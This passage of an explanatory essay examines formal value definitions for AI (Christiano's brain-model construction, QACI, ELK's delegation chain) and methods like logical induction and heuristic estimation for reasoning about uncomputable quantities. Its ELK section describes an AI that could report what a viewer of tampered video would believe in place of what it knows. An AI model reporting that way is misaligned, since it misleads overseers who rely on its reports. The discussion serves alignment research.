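The rough sketch describes its own construction as "highly uncomputable". This is true of the 2023 version too, though one part of it is easier to approximate than one might expect. Leake and Persson need a measure of simplicity for programs and other objects, which they write K⁻. They require only that it give every object some weight, that the weights add up to 1, and that simpler objects get more. The formula they offer as a possibility is

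K⁻(x) = (1/Z) · Σ 1 / (2^|i| · (n + 1))², summed over all programs i and step counts n for which UTM(i, n) = Encode(x).

Here |i| is the length of program i in bits, UTM(i, n) is the contents of a universal Turing machine's tape after it has run i for n steps, and Encode(x) is x written as a bit string. Z is the constant that makes the weights add up to 1.

The formula never asks whether a program halts. For any i and n, a computer can run the program for n steps and look at the tape. There are infinitely many combinations to check, but the ones it leaves out cannot add much. There are 2^l programs of length l, each with a factor of 4^(−l), so together they contribute a factor of 2^(−l). If we check every program of up to L bits for t steps, the total weight we have missed is at most

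(π²/6) · 2^(−L) + 2/t.

The first term covers the longer programs and the second covers the later steps of the shorter ones. With L = 20 and t = 1,000,000, the error is less than four millionths, and the calculation takes about two trillion steps, few enough for ordinary hardware.

The universal prior offers no such guarantee, because a ten-bit program that has been running for a trillion steps could still finish and add its full weight. In K⁻, a program's possible contribution shrinks as it runs, so a computer can calculate the sum before division by Z to any desired accuracy for every x. It can do the same for Z if it can recognize which strings encode an object of the right kind. The weights for universes and moments also shrink at known rates, so the same method appears to work for them.

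The guarantee has little practical use for the objects that matter in QACI. A program that extracts a file from the physics of a whole universe might take thousands of bits to write. Even a 1,000-bit program contributes at most around 10^(−602), and to detect a contribution that small we would have to run each candidate for about 10^602 steps. That makes this part of the definition infeasible to compute, like the prime count, but not uncomputable.

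The problem arises when Leake and Persson apply K⁻ to f and g, which they require to halt on every input. To calculate Z, we then have to add up the weights of only the programs that always halt. No method of successive guesses can identify those programs in every case, and a short argument shows that no such method can settle on Z either.

If one could, a halting oracle would let us calculate Z to any accuracy. We could also use the oracle to find programs that fail to halt on some input, and subtract the weight of each from the computable total for all programs. The remainder would approach Z. Once the gap was smaller than the weight of a program we had not yet removed, that program would have to halt on every input, because removing it would take the remainder below Z. The oracle would thus let us decide whether any given program halts on every input, which is known to be impossible with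 a halting oracle alone. In this respect QACI is harder to evaluate than Christiano's definition, which successive guesses do settle when H is the shortest program that fits exactly.

Leake and Persson could probably repair this. Their formula already divides each pair's weight by its running time, so they could admit programs that sometimes run forever and rely on that penalty to handle them. They would also have to change the rule for choosing between states of the world, which keeps, for each pair of programs, only the highest-weight states in which the file appears. If two weights are exactly equal, we can never prove it by approximating them more closely, because a tiny difference might still emerge. Successive guesses can handle this by assuming a tie until a difference appears, but no error bound is possible.

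EvalMath is harder to repair. Leake and Persson say only that it interprets text in "some formal language" and returns the empty set if the text does not evaluate properly. If the language can express "1 if this machine halts, otherwise 0", then EvalMath has to solve the halting problem. If it can express all of arithmetic, some of the questions written in it cannot be computed even with a halting oracle. If it is as expressive as set theory, a user could write an expression whose value the usual axioms do not determine.

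The user's text can also call QACI and evaluate whatever comes back, so the language has to describe its own evaluation. Alfred Tarski proved that a language that gives every statement of arithmetic a truth value cannot fully describe its own evaluation. Some texts must therefore count as failing to evaluate, and the definition does not yet determine which. For example, a user might return an expression that means "whatever the answer to this same question evaluates to", a description that every scoring function satisfies.

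Using an ordinary programming language would be simpler. EvalMath would run the text as a program and return the empty set if the program never finished, much as Christiano's definition returns a default. But a program that could detect when EvalMath returned the empty set for another program would have a halting oracle, so the designers would have to prevent that or accept a definition whose value successive guesses may not converge to. Using an ordinary language would also remove much of the mathematical oracle that Leake regards as an advantage.

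Only finitely many possible answers fit in a file of fixed length, so in principle a finite table could list what each one evaluates to. But someone would have to know the entries to write the table, as with the payoffs for halting machines.

### What the agent would have to find out

An agent with Christiano's goal starts with recordings of a brain. Most of what it doesn't know is mathematical, namely which program is the shortest that fits the recordings and what H would do in T. An agent with Ku's goal would also be uncertain about its input, a complete causal model of the world, because nobody has one. Ku expected a scaled-down version to rely on heuristics and whatever data about humans it could get. She thought the exact definition would still matter because it would specify what the AI was trying to estimate.

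QACI requires the least from its designers at the start, since they only supply three files. The agent then has to work out which universe contains the files, where they are in it, and how the user would have responded to a different file. Leake argues that this is less hopeless than it looks from the formula. People who know a certain boy can say that he is more likely to be thinking about his father than about the pope's uncle, even though nobody can compute the history of the universe up to the moment when he sits in a certain room. The AI could make similar guesses and ask people for help. Under this plan, logical uncertainty is part of the AI's beliefs and does not appear in the definition of its goal.

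The argument is convincing for the first interval, which involves a real person, a familiar room and a week of work. It gets weaker as the chain of calls grows. The thousandth copy of the user opens a file of notes from people who have built on one another's results and consulted an impossible oracle, and the agent has little experience to help it predict what such notes would contain. This makes the later intervals almost as remote from ordinary life as T. Unlike with T, the agent need not predict how a human mind would change over centuries, because no copy of the user lives through more than a week. But each copy knows only as much about the earlier work as its predecessors could fit into the file.

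## Assigning probabilities to facts that cannot be computed

An agent with one of these goals needs probabilities for sentences such as "U is greater than 0.5". Standard probability theory does not help an agent that has not worked out U, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem, so every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies it. The reasoner therefore has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has worked out the digit.

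Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the assumption that a reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to a 1962 book by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. One partial remedy is to require the reasoner to believe a consequence only after somebody has proved that it follows, but this leaves open what the reasoner should believe before the proof.

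The usual argument for the rules of probability doesn't help here. According to that argument, a bookmaker could offer anyone who breaks the rules a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't, so by this standard, simple ignorance would count as irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the reasoner can't be reliably exploited by betting strategies that a program can work out quickly. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents their method, logical induction, as one answer to how confident an agent should be about an unfamiliar program before any proof is available.

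### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction begins with a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list of theorems each day and never removes one. On day n, the list might contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

On day n, the reasoner assigns each sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ) by setting a price between $0 and $1 at which it must buy or sell shares in φ. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

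Each trader is a program that produces an order on each day n. The order can depend on all the prices so far, and the time allowed to compute it grows only polynomially with n. A simple trader might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

We can't judge the traders by waiting for their shares to pay out, because some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on proof, their prices would reflect the probability that a sentence is provable, not that it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every "world" consistent with the theorems published so far. A world assigns true or false to every sentence and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

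Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader has made at least $5, even though neither sentence will ever pay out. Under this rule, the prices of an unprovable sentence and its negation must also sum to $1 in the limit.

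A trader exploits the market if its net worth, measured each day in every world still allowed on that day, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose 50 cents a day in some worlds. From then on every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day for as long as it keeps buying. This trader exploits the market because its gains can grow without limit while its possible loss is limited. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

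### Finding prices that no trader can beat

The reasoner has to set prices that traders can't profit from, so the prices depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on the prices. This could make such prices impossible to find. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out this sudden switch from buying to selling by requiring each order to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

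For one sentence the calculation is easy. Suppose one trader wants 0.6 − p shares at price p, and another wants 0.3 − p. (A negative number is an order to sell.) If we count half of the first trader's order and a quarter of the second's, the total is zero when

½(0.6 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.5. The price is a weighted average of the two traders' opinions.

With many sentences, one trader's order for φ may depend on the price of ψ, and we have to find all the prices together. The construction uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The map here is

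new price of φ = old price of φ + net number of shares of φ that traders order at the old prices,

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. If the map leaves the prices unchanged, then for each sentence the orders cancel out, or the traders are buying at $1, or they are selling at $0. None of these can earn them anything. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to such a point that the combined order on day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The gains over all days therefore add up to less than $1.

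The last step is to combine infinitely many traders into one. The algorithm lists every efficient trader and, on day n, includes the first n of them. Without a spending limit, one trader's losses could cancel out another's winnings, so the algorithm runs a version of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, and gives the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). All the versions together can lose at most $2. If any trader could exploit the prices, one of its budgeted versions would too, and the combination would gain an unlimited amount. But the combination gains less than $1, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

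The procedure is computable but far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is useful for this problem because it shows what a reasoner with limited deductive powers can achieve in principle.

### What the prices learn before the proofs arrive

The guarantees follow from the criterion because if any of them failed, some trader could get rich, which the criterion rules out. For example, every price settles down, because if one kept swinging between below 40 cents and above 60, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. The prices the market settles on are also consistent with one another, with $1 for every theorem and $0 for every contradiction.

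The more surprising guarantees are about sentences that the deductive process has not yet reached. Suppose a slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. Running the program proves each single case, though the run for input n may take far longer than n days. Even so, the price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones. A program must be able to write down the sentences in the pattern quickly, but their proofs can be any length.

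Very remote digits of π have no apparent pattern. Let dₙ be the digit at position A(n, n), where A is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that A(4, 4) is already too large to write out in digits. Suppose a share that pays $1 if dₙ is a 7 stays at 15 cents for all large n. A trader can sell a share, wait for the deductive process to reach that digit, and then sell a share in a later one. After 100 sales it has received $15 and paid out about $10. It has only one bet open at a time, so its possible losses stay limited while its profit grows. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. So if these digits are as irregular as they seem and no efficient method predicts them, the price on day n has to approach 10 cents. Each price moves to $0 or $1 after the deductive process proves what the digit is.

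Logical inductors are also calibrated, in a limited sense. If the fraction of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. But the fraction need not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list in which one remote digit of π decides a single sentence, the next digit decides the next ten sentences, the digit after that decides the next hundred, and so on. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should price each sentence at 50 cents, and may then see a billion of them in a row turn out true.

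Questions about U are likely to resemble that list, because a single fact, such as whether H would become selfish after long reflection, could decide H's verdict on millions of possible futures. An agent could reasonably assign 50 per cent to each verdict, and nearly all of them could still turn out the same way.

A logical inductor's expectation of a quantity also approaches what it expects its own later expectation to be. An agent reasoning like this would not think "U seems low today, but tomorrow I will think it is high", because if it foresaw a rise, it would already have raised its estimate.

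### When the axioms settle U

To get from prices to an estimate of U, Garrabrant and colleagues define the expectation on day n as

Eₙ(U) = (1/n) · Σ Pₙ("U > i/n"), summed over i from 0 to n − 1.

Suppose that on day 4 the prices of "U > 0", "U > 0.25", "U > 0.5" and "U > 0.75" are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20. The estimate of U is their average, about 0.64. The formula requires the axioms to prove that the expression has exactly one value between 0 and 1. Christiano's definition meets this condition once it includes a default for computations that never end and a rule for ties between equally short programs. QACI doesn't meet it until somebody specifies what EvalMath does with every text.

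A quantity might be defined as 1 if machine M halts and 0 otherwise. If M halts after 10^100 steps, the record of its run proves that it halts, so the estimate converges to 1, and it may be close to 1 long before day 10^100. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of machines that all halt, the probability assigned on day n to "the n-th machine halts" approaches 1 as n grows, however long the machines run. If the machines instead provably never halt, that probability approaches 0.

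But no program can tell us in general how long the price of a provable sentence takes to approach $1. Suppose a program could give us, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also searching for a margin and a later day on which the price is outside that margin. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second succeeds, because its price settles below $1, as Garrabrant and colleagues show. No program can decide provability for every sentence, so no program can give us these days.

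The criterion also allows bad prices on any finite number of days. We could set every price to $0 on day 23 and the result would still be a logical inductor. Good long-run beliefs would not help an agent that had to act on day 23.

The guarantees about learning ahead of proof cover infinite sequences of sentences, but U is a single number, which seriously limits their use for U. To benefit from them, the agent has to treat U as one member of a family of numbers, some of which it can check. The obvious family is Uₜ, the number the person submits within t steps of computation, or 0 by default if they submit none. For every t that a real machine could reach, the person has barely begun, so Uₜ is 0. However many of these values the agent checked, it would learn only the default. Questions about how H would respond after a minute or a day are more informative, and observations of real people are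 relevant to them.

### When the axioms leave U open

If the axioms can't settle whether M halts, as with the 7,910-state machine for ZFC, the true value is 0. But the estimate of a logical inductor over ZFC will never converge to 0.

To see why, suppose the price of "M halts" fell towards $0. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25, and so on, never spending more than its dollar. Because ZFC never refutes "M halts", each share is always worth $1 in some allowed world, so the trader's possible worth would have no limit. The price must therefore settle above $0. A similar argument, with selling in place of buying, shows that it settles below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the price settles at least a constant times 2^(−k) away from both 0 and 1, where k is the length of the shortest program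 that prints the sentence.

This could make an agent choose wrongly forever. Suppose the left button yields 1 if M halts and 0 otherwise, while the right button always yields 0.01. If M never halts, the right button is better. But if the price of "M halts" settles at 2 cents, the agent will keep preferring the left button no matter how long it thinks.

The agent would know almost everything of practical interest about M. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "M halts within f(n) steps" approaches $0 as n grows. The agent stops expecting M to halt within any time it can specify, but it still assigns a small probability to M halting eventually.

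The agent can remove that remainder by accepting a new axiom. Conditioning a logical inductor's probabilities on an extra sentence gives a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. If the new axiom is strong enough to prove that M runs forever, the agent's estimate will go to 0. But no proof from the old axioms would have justified accepting the new one, and a false axiom would corrupt the estimate just as easily.

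Whether U itself is settled depends on details of the value definition. If the designer limits the length and running time of every program involved, a finite calculation proves the value of U and the agent's estimate converges to it. Without limits, the natural way to prove the value would begin by proving that H is the shortest program that fits the recordings. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for any consistent axioms that a program can list, there is a length beyond which they cannot prove that any program is the shortest one for its task. If they could, a short program could search for the first such proof and then perform the task itself, contradicting the proof. For ZFC the limit should be at most tens of thousands of bits, depending on the programming language, and a model of a human brain would need far more. ZFC could then prove the value of U only if it could show that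 every shorter program it can't rule out would lead to the same value, and there is no reason to expect this.

For Christiano's definition without limits, the agent's estimate would probably never converge to U, because a logical inductor always assigns some probability to a shorter program, still running, eventually fitting the recordings. The cruder method of successive guesses does converge when H is the shortest program that fits exactly, because it uses the best candidate found so far.

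Successive guessing and logical induction each have an advantage the other lacks. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general claim, and no exceptions, should approach certainty. Successive guessing has this property for "M never halts". But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can have it for all sentences and also end up with consistent beliefs. (*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) is a paper on what computable inductive methods cannot do.) A designer could let the agent use successive guessing for U alone, but a guess doesn't include a degree of confidence. An agent that treats its current candidate as certainly right cannot weigh a gamble against a safe option. A logical inductor can do that at every stage, but it has a permanent error that may be tiny or large.

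Logical induction does not include a theory of choice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops one for agents without logical omniscience who repeatedly face decision problems, such as bets on remote digits of π. Such bets are eventually settled, but an agent pursuing U never finds out how its earlier decisions scored, so it has no comparable record to learn from.

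### Estimators that minimize average error

A different approach is to set a time limit and find the best estimate possible within it. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) treats the answer to a problem that takes too much computation to solve as a random variable and estimates its expected value. The setting is average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard a problem is on typical instances instead of the worst ones.

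Let f(x) be the correct answer to instance x, and draw x at random from some distribution. Roughly, an efficient estimator P is optimal if every other efficient estimator Q satisfies

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + a negligible amount.

One example is the parity of the number of primes below a large random number, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. If no efficient method can do better than chance, the optimal answer is ½, the same probability a sensible reasoner would assign. Always answering ½ gives an average squared error of ¼, compared with about ½ for always answering 1. Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist in some settings and share many properties with ordinary probabilities.

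Unlike the logical induction criterion, this standard compares performance under a fixed limit on running time. But it applies to a distribution of problems and isn't useful for a single problem, because a very fast program can print any single number without error. To apply the standard to U, a designer would have to treat U as one draw from a population, perhaps of value definitions based on different volunteers, recordings or questions. The choice of population would affect the estimate. An estimator that is optimal over a million volunteers could still be badly wrong about the one whose brain the designer recorded.

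In practice, a trained neural network is the natural candidate for a good estimator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses a predictor that, because its computing resources are limited, would give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to some statements that a long enough deduction would settle. Training can improve these probabilities for statements whose answers we can check. But nobody has even one checked answer for a value definition like Christiano's, so we could only hope that accuracy on ordinary mathematical and human questions carries over.

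### Estimating an output without running the computation

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity from its structure, without a proof or examples to learn from. For example, they predict how many pairs of twin primes, such as 11 and 13, lie below a large number.

If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, the probability that both are prime would be about 1/(ln n)², by the prime number theorem. But if n is a prime above 2, n + 2 is odd, which doubles the estimate. Allowing for divisibility by 3 then reduces it by a quarter, and continuing through all the primes multiplies the original estimate by about 1.32 overall. For twin primes below one billion, the resulting estimate is within 0.03 per cent of the true count, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

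In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether a program could reason like this in general. Their heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments, and returns an estimate of the expression's value. It presumes that quantities are independent until an argument reveals a connection, and each new argument can overturn the previous estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, much as a logical inductor should not expect its estimate to rise. The main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians find convincing and rejects spurious ones.

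This approach seems better suited to U than learning from past cases. A logical inductor relies on patterns that have held before, but the agent has no earlier value definitions with known outputs. A heuristic estimator would work from the definition itself. It might start with an uninformative estimate of H's verdict on some future, revise it after an argument that H dislikes cruelty, and revise it again after an argument that long isolation changes what H dislikes. Such arguments could be available even though the simulation cannot be run. However, the estimate would depend on which arguments somebody had found, and missing one important argument could make it badly wrong.

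Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since adopted a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks. Sampling means running a network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *AlgZoo* states the central conjecture, the matching sampling principle: given suitable advice, some method that reasons from the network's structure has a mean squared error no larger than that of sampling, for any computing budget. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how the center would like to use such methods to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

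For example, suppose an artificial neuron's input follows the standard bell curve, and the neuron outputs the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. We can calculate this in one step, while an average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input also roughly follows a bell curve. An estimator can therefore use the averages and spreads in one layer to estimate those in the next. A refinement called cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced for use on simpler arithmetic, also tracks departures from the bell curve.

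*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that this works for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets that span seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The advantage was even greater for rare outputs, which sampling often fails to produce even once. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the center also reports methods that compete with sampling on several problems outside neural networks, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

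These results are the best evidence so far that a program can estimate a computation's output without running it, but they concern averages over random inputs to networks with random weights. H would be one specific brain model, with a structure shaped by a lifetime, and U is the result of one long interaction. The center's methods do not yet handle even trained networks, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that handling them is essential for practical use.

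Matching the accuracy of sampling is also too weak a standard for U. Running a small network once takes little compute, so matching the accuracy of a million runs is a real achievement. But if the person thinks for millions of years and uses T's power freely, no physically possible amount of compute would be enough for even one run of H in T. A method could therefore return an arbitrary number for U and still match sampling at every feasible amount of compute.

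## Learning about the definition by observing people

An agent might learn more about U from people than from mathematics. In his 2012 post, Christiano argued that an AI could have well-founded beliefs about U without being able to compute it, because people already do. We expect the person in T to give a low number to an AI that tortures humans. An AI that can carry out any reasoning that we can would expect the same, so it would avoid torture. He later made a similar claim on Arbital about two questions in decision theory: how to define what would happen if the AI took a given action, and how probable each possible world is. He wrote that an AI should be able to do whatever work he would do to answer them at least as well as he could, and that it should behave sensibly in the meantime, as he would.

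For the argument about U to hold, the AI only has to realize roughly what the definition describes, perhaps by noticing that it can learn about the definition by watching people or asking them. Christiano added the condition that the process in T has to work for the reasons we think it does. If the person would reach a good verdict in a way nobody has imagined, our knowledge of ordinary people would be a poor guide to that verdict.

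### Hiding the brain data behind a hash

A reader of the post challenged the assumption that the AI could do any reasoning we can. The reader's argument uses a cryptographic hash, a code that a computer calculates from a file. According to Oregon State University's *Cryptographic Hash*, the same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the file from the hash except by trying every possible file.

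Suppose the designers leave the brain recordings out of the definition and include only their hash, h. The definition then begins with a search:

D = the file of N bits whose hash is h,

H = the shortest program that fits D.

The search would take impractically long, but nobody has to run it, just as nobody has to run H. The search recovers the original recordings, so H and U are the same as before.

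The hash has to be unusually long for this to work. Columbia University's *Cryptographic Hash Functions* explains that the most common hash function today produces 256 bits whatever the length of the file. A terabyte of recordings has about eight trillion bits, so an enormous number of other files of that length would share its 256-bit hash. Nobody could find one in practice, but an idealized search would, and it would almost certainly return gibberish instead of the recordings. The reader therefore specified a hash long enough to avoid collisions. If the hash is 100 bits longer than the file and behaves like random output, the chance that any other file of the same length matches is about 2^(−100).

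The designers still know as much about U as they did before, because they never learned about it by reading the recordings. They expect U to be low for torture because they know that the data came from a person. But an AI that has only the formula can't discover that D describes a brain, let alone the brain of someone who hates cruelty, unless it can break the hash. The reader concluded that we can't safely assume the AI can follow our reasoning.

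The recordings might not help the AI much either. The reader doubted that an AI could turn raw brain data into a usable model of a human with the computing power it might have at first, even if that power was within a factor of about a hundred of what a brain simulation normally needs.

### Connecting the formula with people

Christiano replied that the AI doesn't have to find this reasoning for itself. If it recognizes that people are good at predicting other people, it can borrow their methods or ask them. The reader answered that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow anything, and that asking wouldn't work either, because we don't know how to define "torture" formally. The reader asked what questions the AI would ask and how we could answer them.

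The lack of a formal definition of torture looks less serious today than it did in 2012. Language models have learned from ordinary text how people use the word, and they can usually classify an act as torture or not without one. But people's opinions about torture are relevant to U only if the AI believes the formula has something to do with people.

To believe this, the AI has to consider how its goal came to be defined, namely that somebody scanned a volunteer, saved the data and put the data or its hash into the code. This history is irrelevant to an AI that treats U purely as mathematics. The logical inductor described earlier learns only from theorems, so somebody would have to add observations to its list of facts. If the code contains only the hash, an AI that does investigate would find it hard to reverse but could easily check data against it. If the AI found the original recordings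 on an old disk, it could quickly calculate their hash, and a match would leave practically no doubt that they were the right data. If the designers had destroyed the recordings, the AI would have to rely on their notes and what they told it.

The AI also needs a prior over environments, meaning a probability, assigned before it observes anything, for each way its surroundings could be. Christiano thought this should be something like the universal prior, since without one the AI might not know how to build infrastructure. He was unsure whether an AI with a complicated U would have such a prior, but thought that if it did, it could probably work out where its goal came from.

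The universal prior helps because it favours explanations that account for several things at once. A hypothesis that includes humans and a brain scanner can explain both what the AI sees through its cameras and the patterns in the recordings. One that treats the recordings as unrelated to the humans gets less weight, because it needs a longer program to describe those patterns separately. A hash has no visible patterns, so the AI would need other evidence. The same prior might lead the AI to suspect that somebody is simulating its surroundings, which is a separate danger.

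Another reader suggested that the AI could ask the hypothetical person in T which prior to use. But the AI needs a prior before it can estimate what that person would answer. A third participant pointed out that the AI needs some operating principles at the start, which should be good enough to begin with and open to fundamental correction later.

Finally, the AI has to infer how a person in T would behave by observing people who eat, sleep, live among others and have limited computers. The inference is strongest for judgments that hardly vary with circumstances. For example, almost everyone the AI could observe objects to torture, whether they are rich or poor, alone or in company. The AI would find much less evidence about how someone would choose between two good futures after a thousand years of thought.

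A weak connection between the formula and people could still be useful. Let q be the probability that the formula describes someone like the people the AI has observed. Then

E[U | a] = q · E[U | a, it does] + (1 − q) · E[U | a, it does not].

Suppose that if the formula does describe such a person, protecting people has an expected score of 0.8 and torturing them 0.05, and that otherwise each scores 0.5. If the AI assigns probability q = 0.9 to the formula describing such a person, its estimates are 0.77 for protecting and 0.095 for torturing. With q = 0.01, they are 0.503 and 0.4955, so the AI still prefers to protect people, but only by 0.0075. If torture scored 0.51 under the other hypotheses, perhaps because it freed some resources, its estimate would rise to about 0.505 and the AI would choose it.

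### A goal defined through real people

Christiano later gave up much of the 2012 construction. In a reply under the question *What is paul-boxing*, he described the brain model as mostly superseded and wrote that, realistically, the box had never been necessary. He considered the other half of the idea, finding out what a person would decide in a favourable environment, more important. He recommended defining value indirectly, through instructions such as "do whatever it is that people want", and asking people when the time comes.

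*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, includes a new definition in an appendix. Most of the report is about ELK, the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot check. Its running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If a robber tampers with the camera, the video may still show the diamond after it is stolen, and the AI may know that it is gone. A "direct translator" would report what the AI knows, while a "human simulator" would give the answer that a person watching the video would believe.

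The new definition assumes a solution to a limited version of ELK, in which the AI honestly answers questions that people can understand and that have clear answers. For example, the user might ask whether the person in tomorrow's video is really them or a doppelganger. But the user can't ask directly whether a distant future is good, because the answer may depend on concepts that nobody has yet.

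The user judges only what happens to them over the next day or so, and uses this to decide whom to trust with later decisions. Suppose the AI is considering whether to lock a door. If it does, tomorrow's version of the user will have eaten, and if it doesn't, they will have missed a meal. The user would probably prefer to delegate to the one who has eaten. That person then chooses a delegate in the same way, and so on:

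H₁ = the possible person to whom the user would most like to delegate,

Hₖ₊₁ = the possible person to whom Hₖ would most like to delegate.

The numbered H's are people in futures that the AI is considering, not brain models like H. Nobody has to live through the whole chain, because the AI predicts what each delegate would choose. After many steps the chain reaches a person whom the report calls H_limit, and the AI takes the action that it predicts H_limit would like best. The delegates should have become wiser along the way, so H_limit may be able to judge a distant future that today's user could not. (With an uncertain future, each person chooses a probability distribution over delegates, which raises questions about how to combine their preferences.)

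The definition replaces the abstract reasoning that worried Christiano about the 2012 version with simple predictions about humans and predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make anyway. He also did not expect a realistic solution to ELK to elicit mathematical facts like U, which are far too complex for people to derive and which people can learn about only through correlations with the physical world. Somebody would have to work out why the hypothetical person should behave like real people. Christiano expected the people the AI consults to do that work, and he preferred to define the goal through their reasoning from the start.

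The AI therefore no longer needs to connect a formula with the people it sees. The drawback is that the goal now depends on the AI's beliefs, whereas U was a fixed number whatever the AI believed. The delegates come from the futures the AI is considering, so a change in its model of the world can change who they are and what they want.

### What the AI has to predict

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the AI needs to keep people safe, acquire resources and influence that they could use for many purposes, and act on their wishes once they have worked them out. This does not require predicting in any detail what distant people will think. The AI can be fairly confident, for example, that future people will be unhappy if they have lost all power. An unaligned AI that seeks power has to reason similarly about future copies of itself, so the long chain should not put an aligned AI at much of a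 disadvantage.

The center did not want AI to take over people's moral deliberation. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* includes a comment from someone working on the project who hoped AI would give people the time and safety to work out what they want. Every proposal the commenter had seen for replacing that process seemed really bad to them.

This plan assumes that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy, even while the AI competes for resources. It also assumes that people will accept that AI systems will mostly wait for them to decide what is good, that the AI's reasoning about people is at least as good as the report's, and that the people are basically sensible. The assumption about safety is the most demanding, because an AI that could protect people only by falling behind its rivals would have no good futures to choose from.

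Small mistakes could also accumulate. If each daily choice of delegate had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chain would have about a 69 per cent chance of lasting a year and less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting ten. The report accepts this risk because people already face it without AI, since their choices today influence what kind of person they will be tomorrow. That is a fair reply for slow, ordinary changes, but delegates may also change because somebody manipulates them.

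Suppose a brilliant marketer wants the world to contain more paperclips and shows the user a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the user devotes their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any step, so an honest AI that answers only questions people can understand might never mention the advertisement. The report tentatively proposes comparing many futures that look equally good to the user today. If almost every version of the user who saw a different advertisement thinks the paperclips are a mistake, the AI should distrust the version who wants to make them.

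This comparison can go wrong if the normal outcome is rare among the conditions the AI considers. Suppose people stay sane only in air of a particular composition, and go mad slowly and imperceptibly in any other. Madness would be the usual result across all the atmospheres the AI could imagine, so the comparison would favour madness. The AI would have to give extra weight to conditions that resemble those people are used to. It would also have to ask what its rivals could have done differently, though, according to the report, it may not be possible to get answers to such questions.

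### Delegates who would lose their own world

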